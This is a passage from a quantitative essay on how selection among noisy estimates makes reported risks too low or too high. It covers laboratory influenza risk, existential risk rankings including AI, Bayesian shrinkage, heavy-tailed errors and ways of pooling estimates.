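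| Chance, with errors of two orders of magnitude | The lowest of ten would be this low in 6% of cases |
| Better safeguards and chance | The safeguards make his laboratory 1,000 times safer than average; with errors of one order of magnitude, the lowest of ten would be this low in 21% of cases |
| Optimistic assumptions | His factors of 10, 100 and 100 have no real effect |

The first two rows assume normally distributed log errors and ten independent estimates. The real estimates were fewer and used much of the same data, so the pure selection model fits poorly. The model also assumes that everyone estimates the same risk, but each laboratory has a different risk. If Fouchier's laboratory was the safest, an accurate estimate of its risk should have been the lowest.

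His adjustments suggest that self-interest may have influenced his estimate. He lowered it at every step and never raised it to account for unreported infections or for material that leaves the laboratory by mistake. But someone writing to describe safeguards would also make mostly downward adjustments, and he published every factor so that others could challenge it. The highest estimates came from opponents of the research, who also had positions to defend. Lipsitch and Inglesby had supported a moratorium, and Klotz and Sylvester wanted a ban.

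The US Department of Homeland Security, which planned the Kansas centre, first estimated the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years, then lowered it to 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester quote a National Research Council committee that thought even the original figure might be too low and attributed the revised one to "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

Detailed accident records from individual laboratories would help show how much of the difference in risk is real. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for such records in 2015. As late as January 2026, the US government's audit office (GAO) recommended in *High Risk Research* that the health department publish more about how it assesses the risk of this research.

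The absence of a pandemic can't settle the dispute either. Even at the highest rate given by Lipsitch and Inglesby, 14 laboratories working for ten years would have an 87% chance of causing no pandemic.

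## When does selection exaggerate a risk instead?

Selection favours estimates that are too high when someone compares many threats and concentrates on the one that looks worst, whereas letting whoever finds a project safest go ahead favours estimates that are too low. Overestimation of this kind is a case of the optimizer's curse. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) gives an example with two threats in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* Threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. A researcher estimates B almost correctly at 1.1% but puts A at 2%, eight times too high, so A wrongly looks like the bigger threat.

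The direction of the error therefore depends on what people compare and which estimate they act on.

| Estimates compared | Estimate acted on | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers' estimates of one project | The lowest, because its author goes ahead | Too low |
| One investor's estimates of many projects | The lowest, because the investor wants a safe project | Too low |
| One regulator's estimates of many projects | The highest, because the regulator inspects the worst first | Too high |
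| A research field's estimates of many threats | The highest, because it attracts attention and money | Too high |

### A simulation of a hundred threats

In June 2026, titotal simulated the last of these cases. The simulation first draws a true probability of extinction for each of 100 threats. These follow a power law whose density falls as the square of the probability, with a floor of one in ten million. The chance that a threat's true probability exceeds x is then

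10⁻⁷ ÷ x,

so one threat in ten is above one in a million and one in a hundred is above one in 100,000. In terms of the tail index, which is one less than the exponent of the density, this is a fat tail with an index of 1.

Each true probability then gets a lognormal error with a spread of two decades:

estimate = true probability × 10^(2 × Z),

where Z is a standard normal draw, as before. Any estimate above 100% counts as 100%. The simulation picks the threat with the highest estimate, compares that estimate with the threat's true probability, and repeats the whole process several thousand times.

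The top threat typically appeared to have a probability of around 1%, when its true probability was around one in a million. The median overstatement was a factor of 60,000. In one run, the researcher would have estimated the top threat's probability at 6.64% when it was actually 0.00002%.

A short calculation nearly reproduces this result. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the largest of 100 errors with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude averages about five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. The actual figure is somewhat smaller because the selected threat is sometimes a more dangerous one with a less extreme error. A numerical calculation that allows for this gives a median of about 55,000.

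On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.43, compared with 2 for the errors. The errors therefore account for about 95% of the variance in the estimates and mostly determine how the 100 threats rank. The most dangerous threat typically has a true probability of about one in 70,000.

### Changing the assumptions

titotal also varied the settings.

| Setting | Median overstatement of the top threat |
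|---|---|
| Original settings | 60,000 |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | About a million |
| Exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 decades | Over 100 |
| Every threat understated 1,000-fold on average | Still at least about ten |

The choice of 100 threats is debatable. The philosopher Toby Ord gave figures for ten in his book *The Precipice*, but titotal argues that threats dismissed after a rough calculation also count, since a different mistake could have put them on the list. With 1,000 threats, the top estimate would exceed 100% in about half the runs if the simulation didn't cap it, so the cap limits further exaggeration. With a floor of one in ten million, no threat can be overstated by more than a factor of ten million.

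General optimism or pessimism multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. Optimism could cancel the exaggeration, but under the original settings, researchers would have to understate every threat by a factor of about 60,000 to bring the typical top estimate back to the truth.

The spread of the errors affects the overstatement much more than most other settings do. titotal's rough rule is that each extra order of magnitude of spread multiplies the overstatement by 100. Calculation suggests a steeper rise at first, from a factor of about 100 when the spread is one order of magnitude to about 55,000 when it is two.

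For smaller errors there is a simple formula. If a is the exponent of the true probabilities and s is the spread of the errors in decades, the top threat is typically overstated by about

10^(2.303 × (a − 1) × s²),

as long as its estimate is far above the floor. This follows from the power law. With an exponent of 2, threats a tenth as dangerous are ten times as common within an equally wide range on a log scale, so a high estimate is more likely to come from a smaller threat overstated than from a larger one understated. For an exponent and spread of 1.5, the formula gives a factor of about 400, which fits the fourth row of the table.

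Ord described his own uncertainty as roughly a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls this surprisingly precise and suggests the figures could perhaps be 10 to 50 times too high or too low. If a factor of three is the standard deviation of the errors, the formula gives an overstatement by a factor of only about 3.3 when the exponent is 2. The case for an enormous exaggeration therefore depends largely on how accurate such estimates are.

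### The advantage of being uncertain

Threats that are harder to estimate are more likely to reach the top of a ranking because their errors are larger. To measure this effect, titotal divided the threats into two equal groups with the same distribution of true probabilities. "Grounded" threats had errors of one order of magnitude, and "speculative" ones had errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times more dangerous than the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times more dangerous.

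The post describes 50 threats of each kind. For groups of that size, the calculated apparent ratio is about 110, and the true ratio is about 3 in the other direction. Groups of 100 reproduce the published figures. The conclusion is the same for both sizes.

The reversal can happen even in a small group. Under these assumptions, a grounded threat with an estimate of one in 10,000 typically has a true probability of about one in a million. A speculative threat with an estimate of 1% looks a hundred times more likely, but its true probability is typically about one in three million.

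The same pattern appears in titotal's simulation of charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Its 15 well-studied and 15 speculative charities were equally effective on average, but errors in estimating the speculative ones were four times larger. A speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time. Choosing only among the well-studied charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a related 2012 result by Denrell and Liu that the most extreme performers are not the best ones when extreme results indicate unreliability. This result requires reliability to vary enough between the options.

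Ord put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. Since 100 is less than 175, titotal argues, Ord could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the bigger threat if he also thought the AI estimate was much more uncertain. This argument assumes that the true probabilities of both threats came from the same distribution. Someone with specific reasons to think AI more dangerous than a typical threat would not make that assumption.

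Uncertainty can also raise estimates when no one is ranking risks. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a man who knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to rule out an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano, so he gives it a 5% chance over 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes his about 700 times too high. If people do this more often for unfamiliar threats, it pushes those threats even further up the ranking.

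An exaggerated estimate can still identify the best choice. MaxReith, a commenter on the 2026 post, pointed out that when all threats are equally uncertain, no strategy does better on average than picking the threat with the highest estimate. That threat will fall short of its estimate, but so would the others. A threat with a lower estimate can be the better choice only when uncertainty differs between threats.

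### Does this show that estimates for AI are far too high?

The strength of the conclusion depends first on the assumed true probabilities. Commenter dan.pandori objected that nearly all fell between one in ten million and one in 100,000, while the errors spanned about eight orders of magnitude. He thought this choice fully explained the result, although he later called his case for smaller errors very weak. Another commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, replied that drawing more threats would widen the range of true probabilities but also create more chances for huge errors.

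titotal responded with the rerun in which the exponent and the spread were both 1.5. In the run he showed, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude more likely to cause extinction than the least dangerous, yet the top apparent threat was still overstated about 10,000-fold. The median over many runs was much lower, at just over 100. The rerun supports the claim that a wide range of true probabilities does not remove the effect, but it also shows that modest changes can reduce it several hundredfold.

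The original settings almost rule out a large true risk from the start. Only about one list in a thousand contains a threat with a true probability of 1% or more. Another commenter, Jack_S, also objected that the model assumes dangerous threats away. titotal correctly notes that raising the floor multiplies the estimates and the true probabilities by the same factor, so the overstatement stays the same until estimates reach 100%. But a top estimate of a few per cent is also compatible with very different assumptions.

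| | Original settings | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Number of threats | 100 | 100 |
| Exponent of true probabilities | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest true probability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Spread of errors | 2 decades | 0.5 decades |
| Typical top estimate | 3% | 3% |
| Typical overstatement | 55,000 | 2 |

Someone who knows only that the top estimate is 3% cannot tell which column is right. The spread of all 100 estimates would help, since it would be about ten orders of magnitude in the first case and about five in the second. However, published lists usually omit the threats that researchers dismissed. Reviews such as *Extinction of the human species* collect experts' figures where they exist, but those figures already contain the estimation errors.

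titotal defends the power law by listing other measures of danger that roughly follow one, including earthquake sizes, war deaths and the energy of asteroid impacts. He concedes that this argument is weak, because these measures compare events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, and say little about how probabilities differ between kinds of threat. He also cites a study of 15 natural phenomena that seemed to follow power laws, in which only two clearly did and a third followed a double power law. In his view, most alternatives have thinner tails and would make the exaggeration worse. A fatter tail would reduce it, because the most dangerous threat would stand further above the rest.

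In an earlier article, titotal gives a reason to be careful with such curves. Extending a power law fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks gives a three-in-a-billion chance that an attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. He advises against taking that figure seriously because the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation adds seven more.

The assumed error of two decades is also uncertain, because it is based on disagreement among experts. The true errors could be larger, as titotal notes, but a ranking based on many people's answers could also be more accurate than any one person's. Suppose 30 experts each have errors of two decades and the ranking uses the geometric mean of their estimates. If their errors are independent, the mean has an error of only 0.37 decades, and the formula gives an overstatement by a factor of about two for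 an exponent of 2. If their errors about the same threat have a correlation of 0.5, averaging helps much less, and the top threat is still overstated by a factor of 1,000 to 2,000.

Correlation between threats has the opposite effect, because an error shared by every threat on the list does not change which one ranks highest. The simulation leaves out both kinds of correlation. titotal expects that including correlation between threats would reduce the exaggeration.

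### Was AI selected from a list?

A threat that someone examines for its own sake was not chosen because it ranked highest. If the errors are symmetric, a physicist who picks a threat at random is as likely to underestimate its probability as to overestimate it.

titotal doubts that AI was chosen this way. People ask experts about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, because others have already ranked it as a serious threat. An expert who has never compared threats may still repeat an early exaggeration, or hold the beliefs that produced it. He suggests that the same few threats come top in every list because the people who study them influence one another. As an example, he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, who considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest threat in 1999 and later became convinced that it was AI. titotal finds it harder to tell a similar story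 about nuclear war, which he thinks might be a reason to give that risk more credence.

Jack_S called this an extraordinary claim that needs much more evidence. He says several people identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked or quantified it, and later researchers from very different backgrounds were persuaded by the arguments. He also thinks progress in AI and signs of deceptive behaviour have since provided evidence independent of the original estimates. If he is right, later estimates should have corrected much of any early exaggeration.

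Neither account is easy to test. People can accept an argument independently and still share its flaw, while ideas that spread through a close community are not necessarily wrong. The simulation contains no data about how anyone came to worry about AI. It gives us reason to be generally suspicious of whichever threat tops a long list of poorly supported estimates, but it doesn't justify dividing the estimate for AI by 50,000. titotal himself says the model is too weak to justify a precise number.

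Commenter Jim Buhler questioned whether the comparison has a suitable starting point. Someone who evaluates health charities knows roughly how effective such charities usually are, so an extraordinary result deserves suspicion. Buhler did not see a comparable average for both health charities and attempts to prevent extinction.

### Both errors at once

A ranking of threats could overestimate AI risk, and the developer who goes ahead could still underestimate it. A threat tends to rank higher if the whole field overestimates it, while the developer most likely to build is the one whose individual error is furthest downwards.

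Suppose the field's typical estimate of the risk from a project is 10%, and ten developers make independent lognormal errors around that figure with a spread of one order of magnitude. The lowest estimate is typically 0.29%. Whether this is too low depends on how much the field exaggerates the risk.

| True risk | Field's typical estimate | Lowest of ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Correct | 35 times too low |
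| 1% | 10 times too high | 3.5 times too low |
| 0.1% | 100 times too high | 2.9 times too high |
| 2 in a million | 50,000 times too high | 1,400 times too high |

In the second row, critics are right that the field exaggerates the danger, and regulators are right to distrust the developer. If the acceptable limit is 0.5%, the developer with the lowest estimate goes ahead in all four cases, wrongly in the first two and correctly in the last two. The field's exaggeration and the bias from selecting the lowest estimate cancel when the field overstates the risk by a factor of about 35.

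## How should a suspiciously low estimate be corrected?

A regulator who receives a very low estimate can't look up the true risk, but can correct the estimate with Bayes' rule, as Smith and Winkler recommend in a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The analyst writes down which true values were plausible before the estimate arrived (the prior) and how accurate such estimates tend to be, then uses both to adjust the estimate. This is called shrinkage because the result lies between the estimate and the centre of the prior.

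### Shrinkage in decades

Suppose that projects of a certain kind typically carry a risk of 1%, with a lognormal spread of one decade (a factor of ten). A developer reports 0.01%, and the log errors of such reports are normal, also with a spread of one decade. Let t be the base-10 logarithm of the true probability, so that the prior has its centre at −2 and the report is −4. The plausibility of each t is the prior density multiplied by the chance of such a report if t were true:

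exp(−(t + 2)²/2) × exp(−(t + 4)²/2) = exp(−(t + 3)² − 1).

The right-hand side is a bell curve centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The corrected value is therefore 0.1%, ten times the report. In general, for a prior with centre m and spread τ, and a report x whose errors have spread s,

corrected value = m + (x − m) × τ² ÷ (τ² + s²),

with everything in logarithms.

This value is the middle of a range. A calculation of expected deaths that needs a single probability should use the average over the range, which is higher than the middle because the high probabilities raise it most. With a remaining spread of 0.71 decades, the average is 0.38%, or 3.8 times the middle.

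The result depends on the prior. The corrected value would be 0.4% if the prior's spread were half a decade and 0.025% if it were two decades. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* did not find it obvious which prior to use, and another worried that the correction might just hide old mistakes, because it relies on further estimates. For a new technology, the prior may be as controversial as the report. Writing the prior down at least shows which assumption a low figure depends on.

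Another commenter pointed out that the correction usually doesn't change which option ranks first, because it shrinks all estimates alike unless some are less reliable than others. This matters less for a single risk, because a developer compares it with a limit rather than with other options. Moving the estimate from 0.01% to 0.1% can therefore change the decision.

### Knowing that everyone else was higher

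The calculation so far does not include the other estimators. Suppose the regulator learns that nine other developers assessed the same project and all gave higher figures, but does not learn the figures themselves. If their errors are independent and have the same spread, each developer's estimate exceeds 0.01% with probability Φ(t + 4), where Φ is again the share of the standard normal distribution below a value. The probability that all nine do is Φ(t + 4)^9, which is 21% if the true risk is 0.1% and 81% if it is 1%. Learning that all nine were higher therefore makes a true risk of 1% more probable relative to 0.1%.

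Multiplying this factor into the earlier result gives

exp(−(t + 3)²) × Φ(t + 4)^9.

To find the peak, write u for t + 4 and set the derivative of the logarithm to zero:

u = 1 + 4.5 × φ(u) ÷ Φ(u),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The solution is u = 1.56, so t is −2.44 and the most probable value is 0.37%, or about 0.4%. That is nearly four times the result of shrinkage alone. A cruder method is to add back the 1.54 decades by which the lowest of ten estimates typically falls short, which gives 0.35% without using a prior. The two answers agree here only because the prior's centre happens to be close to them.

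If the regulator has all ten figures, it doesn't need to adjust for the selection. When the errors are independent and normal with equal spread, the average of the ten logarithms contains all the information in the figures about the true risk. Its standard error is 0.32 decades, compared with 0.59 for the lowest estimate after adding back 1.54 decades. Berman and colleagues warn of the same trade-off in randomised experiments, where correcting the winner's result for bias can make it so much noisier that a manager can no longer tell whether to use the winner.

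### A stricter threshold for acting

Developers often have to decide without seeing each other's estimates. Bostrom and colleagues borrow a solution from auctions, in which a careful bidder asks what the item would be worth if their bid were the highest. A developer can likewise assume that everyone else has decided against the project, because their own decision matters only in that case.

In their example, the true value V of an initiative has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have the same distribution. Each of N actors goes ahead if their estimate exceeds a threshold T. At least one does so with probability 1 − F(T − V)^N, so the best common threshold maximises the average of

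V × (1 − F(T − V)^N).

At this threshold T, an actor whose estimate is exactly T and who assumes everyone else's is lower expects a value of zero. A single actor should use T = 0. Bostrom and colleagues give T = 0.54 for two actors and T = 1 for four.

If V measures how many factors of ten a risk lies below the limit, four developers with a limit of 1% should each go ahead only if their own estimate is below 0.1%. When the true risk is 10%, this lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead from 50% to 9%. The stricter threshold rarely blocks a good project, since at least one of the four still goes ahead 94% of the time when the true risk is 0.1%.

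This translation is too lenient because it gives equal and opposite weight to a risk ten times above the limit and a risk ten times below it. Suppose instead that the harm is proportional to the probability of catastrophe and equals the benefit when that probability is at the limit. Then even a lone developer should require an estimate about 14 times below the limit, because the true risk might be much higher than estimated. With four developers, each should require an estimate about 43 times below it.

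The method also requires a lot of shared knowledge. Every actor must know the prior, the distribution of errors, how many others could act and that the errors are independent, and must trust the others to use the same threshold. If one of the four developers ignores the adjustment, the chance that someone goes ahead with a 10% risk rises from 9% to 21%. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real actors will have different priors and overlapping information, that they won't know exactly how many others there are, and that the full calculation will usually be infeasible.

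### Do rational actors escape the curse?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that informal accounts of the unilateralist's curse leave out how much it depends on people acting naively on their own judgment. The post applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 result about juries to a case in which several scientists can each publish a paper that is equally likely to be useful or harmful. Each scientist forms an independent impression that is right with probability q.

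Suppose there are five scientists and q = 75%. One of them has a favourable impression and assumes that the others follow their own impressions. Her decision matters only if the other four all had unfavourable impressions, in which case the chance that the paper is useful is just 3.6%, so she should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody publishes, whatever their impression. She then learns nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own impression.

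The way out is to randomise. Each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability r that makes publishing and staying silent equally attractive:

q ÷ (1 − q) × ((1 − q × r) ÷ (1 − (1 − q) × r))^(N − 1) = 1,

if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. For 15 scientists and q = 75%, r is about 15%. The table compares the results.

| Rule followed by 15 scientists | Harmful paper appears | Useful paper doesn't appear |
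|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own impression | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each with a favourable impression publishes 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational actors escape much of the curse. As the group grows, the chance of a harmful paper levels off at 42% in this example instead of approaching 100%, though that is still a poor result compared with a vote. The post reports mixed evidence on whether people reason this way. In one experiment, individual jurors considered when their vote would be decisive, but the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. Firms bidding in US federal auctions were impressively rational, but they had money at stake and many auctions to learn from, unlike a developer facing a catastrophe that can happen only once.

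Voting requires communication, which is not always possible or safe. Participants may not know of each other, and sharing the information may itself be the disputed act, as with a dangerous scientific result. A vote among those able to act can also be skewed because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, people who judged a project harmful early on may never have developed the ability to carry it out, and so would have no vote. Deferring to national law can have a similar weakness, since the most permissive country then decides.

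### An estimate too low to believe

Suppose the developer reports one in 100 million instead of 0.01%, and the prior is still centred on 1% with a spread of one decade. With normal errors, the corrected estimate is again halfway between the prior and the report on a log scale, at one in 100,000. But if the log errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of one decade, the most probable value is 0.21%. The table shows how the correction changes as the reported probability falls. The normal and Laplace errors have a standard deviation of one decade.

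| Reported risk | Most probable value, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.31% |

The gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and one in 100 million means that the project is unusually safe, the estimate is far too low, or some of each. If errors are normally distributed, two deviations of three orders of magnitude are about 8,000 times more plausible than one of six, because the density of a bell curve falls with the exponential of the squared distance. If errors follow a Student-t distribution, a single error of six orders of magnitude is over eight times more plausible than an even split, and the best explanation is that the project is ordinarily safe and the analysis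 is badly mistaken.

The corrected value in the Student-t column reaches its minimum of about 0.07% when the report is 0.0013%, and lower reports raise it. A developer who knows the rule and wants approval therefore has an incentive to report 0.0013% even if their honest estimate is one in 100 million.

Bruno de Finetti described in 1961 how Bayes' rule can lead to such a rejection of outliers without anyone deleting data. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) summarises the results that followed. Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which an observation loses all influence as it moves further away, so that the estimate returns to its prior value. O'Hagan generalised this in 1979 and introduced the concept of outlier-proneness.

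O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of this work. They criticise models based on normal distributions for producing a compromise that can conflict with both sources of information. The one in 100,000 above is such a compromise, since it lies three decades from both the report and the prior's centre. Heavier tails instead lead to full or partial rejection of one source. The Laplace column shows partial rejection, because the report still lowers the estimated risk by 1.4 decades however extreme the report becomes.

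O'Hagan and Pericchi also say that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. Later work has filled some of the gaps. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025), for example, proves a result of this kind for a broad class of regression models. A risk analysis with thirty linked assumptions is still much more complex than a single number with a known error distribution.

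### When the prior should give way

If the prior has a fatter tail than the errors, the corrected value stays much closer to the report. Suppose the errors are normal with a spread of one decade, while the true risks follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a scale of one decade and the same centre of 1%. A report of one in 100 million is then corrected to one in 21 million. This differs by a factor of about 44,000 from the answer when the errors have the fat tail, even though the report and the typical risk are the same.

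Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, studies this reverse case, in which analysts can trust the data. The aim is a prior that has about the same effect as an ordinary one when it agrees with the data but loses its influence when they conflict. Such a prior suits risks that physical law might rule out. Someone who thinks most proposed experiments are somewhat dangerous should accept that a few cannot cause a disaster, and a reliable calculation could show which.

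If both distributions are Student-t with the same scale, the result has two equal peaks, at 0.28% and at one in 28 million. Averaging them would give a value that nobody has reason to believe. Either the project is exceptionally safe or the analysis contains a blunder, and the regulator can't tell which from the numbers alone and has to read the argument.

In the influenza dispute, the choice between normal and Student-t errors changes the corrected risk by a factor of about 50. If the prior has a spread of one decade and is centred on the middle of Gryphon's range, about five decades above Fouchier's highest figure, normal errors of one decade give a corrected risk of one in 97 million per laboratory-year, and Student-t errors give one in 1.8 million. These figures ignore the difference between onward infection and a pandemic. If Fouchier's safeguards put his laboratory in a different class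 from the others, the prior is wrong and neither correction applies.

### Selecting for safety

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains a related theorem. The paper studies language models trained to maximise an imperfect score, but part of its mathematics applies to any selection on a noisy measure. Let V be what the selector wants, X an independent error and V + X the measured score. The theorem describes how the average of V among all cases scoring above t behaves as t grows.

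The answer depends on the tail of the error X. If X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average of V returns to what it was without selection. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends optimising hard for a flawed measure only if its errors are light-tailed.

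Let V be the number of decades (factors of ten) by which a project is safer than a typical project, which has a 1% risk, and let X be the number of decades by which its estimated risk is too low. A project passes a limit of one in 100 million on estimated risk if V + X is at least 6. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of one decade, the projects that pass are on average about three decades safer than typical ones. If X instead follows a Student-t distribution (3 degrees of freedom, scale one decade), they are only about half a decade safer. Tightening the limit further reduces even that advantage, because a very strict limit mostly selects bad analyses.

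The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, but Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice for the scores they study. It may also fail for risks. For instance, an analyst may get a very low figure by multiplying many factors, and estimates with more factors also have larger errors.

### Pooling several estimates

When several estimates are available, a group can combine them instead of correcting the lowest. For example, five invented estimates of one risk might be 30%, 10%, 4%, 1% and one in a million. The table shows four ways of pooling them, and how the results change if one of the extreme estimates is different.

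| Method | Original estimates | Lowest becomes 1 in a billion | Highest becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.0% | 9.0% | 21% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.72% | 0.18% | 1.3% |
| Median | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The highest estimate accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic mean, while the lowest has practically no effect on it. The geometric mean of odds averages the log odds, so a single extreme low estimate can pull it down without limit. With a limit of 1%, the project would be approved only under this method, and only because of one person's estimate. The four results differ by a factor of up to 12, so a group should choose its method before anyone sees the figures.

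A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Froolow, a blogger with a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people about the steps leading to an AI catastrophe. He replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% before converting them to odds. He notes that an answer of 99.9% then counted as more certain than an answer of 100%. With the same replacement, lowering the lowest estimate in the invented set from one in a million to zero raises the pooled figure from 0.72% to 4.4%.

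Froolow argues that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from an out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, because one unlikely step makes the whole chain of events unlikely. This is a good reason to report the full distribution, but a weaker reason to ignore the mean when deciding about one project. If there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 40%, the median is 0.1%, but the mean, which is the overall chance of catastrophe, is about 8%.

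The right method therefore depends on why the estimates differ. The arithmetic mean is suitable if each estimate describes a different way the world might be and one of them is right. If the estimates all measure the same true value with lognormal errors, and the standard deviation is one decade (a factor of ten), the arithmetic mean tends to be far too high and averaging the logarithms is more accurate. For five such estimates, the mean of the logarithms has a standard error of 0.45 decades, compared with 0.48 for their trimmed mean and 0.54 for their median. The trimmed mean and the median protect against a single wild estimate, and they are only a little less accurate than the mean if the errors are lognormal.

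A majority vote on whether a risk is acceptable offers the same protection because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it effectively uses the median. But robust methods can also discard the only correct estimate. In the ammonia study, taking the median would have removed the exceptionally high figure for the truck connection, along with the reasons for it.

### Checks in practice

One simple correction is to raise any estimate below a certain floor to that floor, to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. If an analysis has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk given a flaw is 1%, the floor is one in 10,000. Applying this floor to the invented set raises the geometric mean of odds from 0.72% to 1.8%.

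A floor is most useful when the estimate feeds into a further calculation, such as a pooled estimate or a comparison of costs and benefits. It is less useful when a project only has to stay under a fixed risk limit, because a floor below the limit doesn't change which projects pass, and a floor above it rejects every project, however safe. Developers also lose the incentive to make a project safer once their estimate reaches the floor.

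Independent re-analysis does more to guard against gross errors. In the earlier model, 5% of analyses contain a gross error. If the true risk is 10%, there is a 12% chance that at least one of ten developers meets a 0.1% risk limit. If each developer also needs a second, fully independent analysis below the limit, that chance falls to about 0.16%. If a tenth of the gross errors come from a source that both analyses share, the chance falls only to 1.4%.

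A second analysis costs money, delays projects and blocks some good ones. The Gryphon assessment alone cost $1.1 million. In the same model, a project with a true risk of 0.01% fails to meet the limit 4% of the time with one analysis and 8% of the time with two. The reviewers also need access to designs that a company may want to keep secret or that are dangerous to circulate.

Who chooses the reviewers also matters. Armstrong observes that when critics challenged them, the influenza researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Such reviewers can catch an arithmetic mistake but are likely to accept the researchers' assumptions. The second analysis also should not start from the first one's result. Berman and colleagues find that when the options in an experiment are about equally good, the least biased method is cross-fitting, which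 uses one part of the data to pick the best option and another to measure how good it is. A fresh analysis of the project with the lowest estimate follows the same principle.

The easiest check is to ask whoever produced the lowest estimate what they left out. Comparing the estimates factor by factor often shows where most of the gap arises, as with the chance of onward spread in the influenza dispute. The regulator can then ask about accidents that nobody notices, safeguards that fail together and material that leaves the building. This takes a few meetings, but it works only if the estimator has published the steps in the calculation, and an estimator determined to keep the total low can adjust other factors.

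Questioning only the lowest estimator also introduces a bias. Suppose five people make unbiased estimates with a spread of a factor of ten, and the group always replaces the lowest with a fresh estimate. Averaged on a log scale, their geometric mean will then be too high by a factor of about 1.7. Asking the highest estimator which safeguards they ignored takes little extra effort and removes this bias.

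None of these methods removes an error that all the estimators share. A second team that uses the same failure data will inherit any errors in it, and a median of five figures that all omit the same danger will omit it too. Shrinkage helps only if the prior comes from a source that doesn't share the error. Suppose the prior and the errors each have a spread of one decade, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Learning that nine others estimated higher then raises a report of 0.01% to only about 0.28%, instead of the 0.37% it would reach if the errors were independent, because the shared part of the error could have lowered all ten estimates. Even unlimited further estimates would leave the true risk uncertain by a factor of about 3.8 in either direction.
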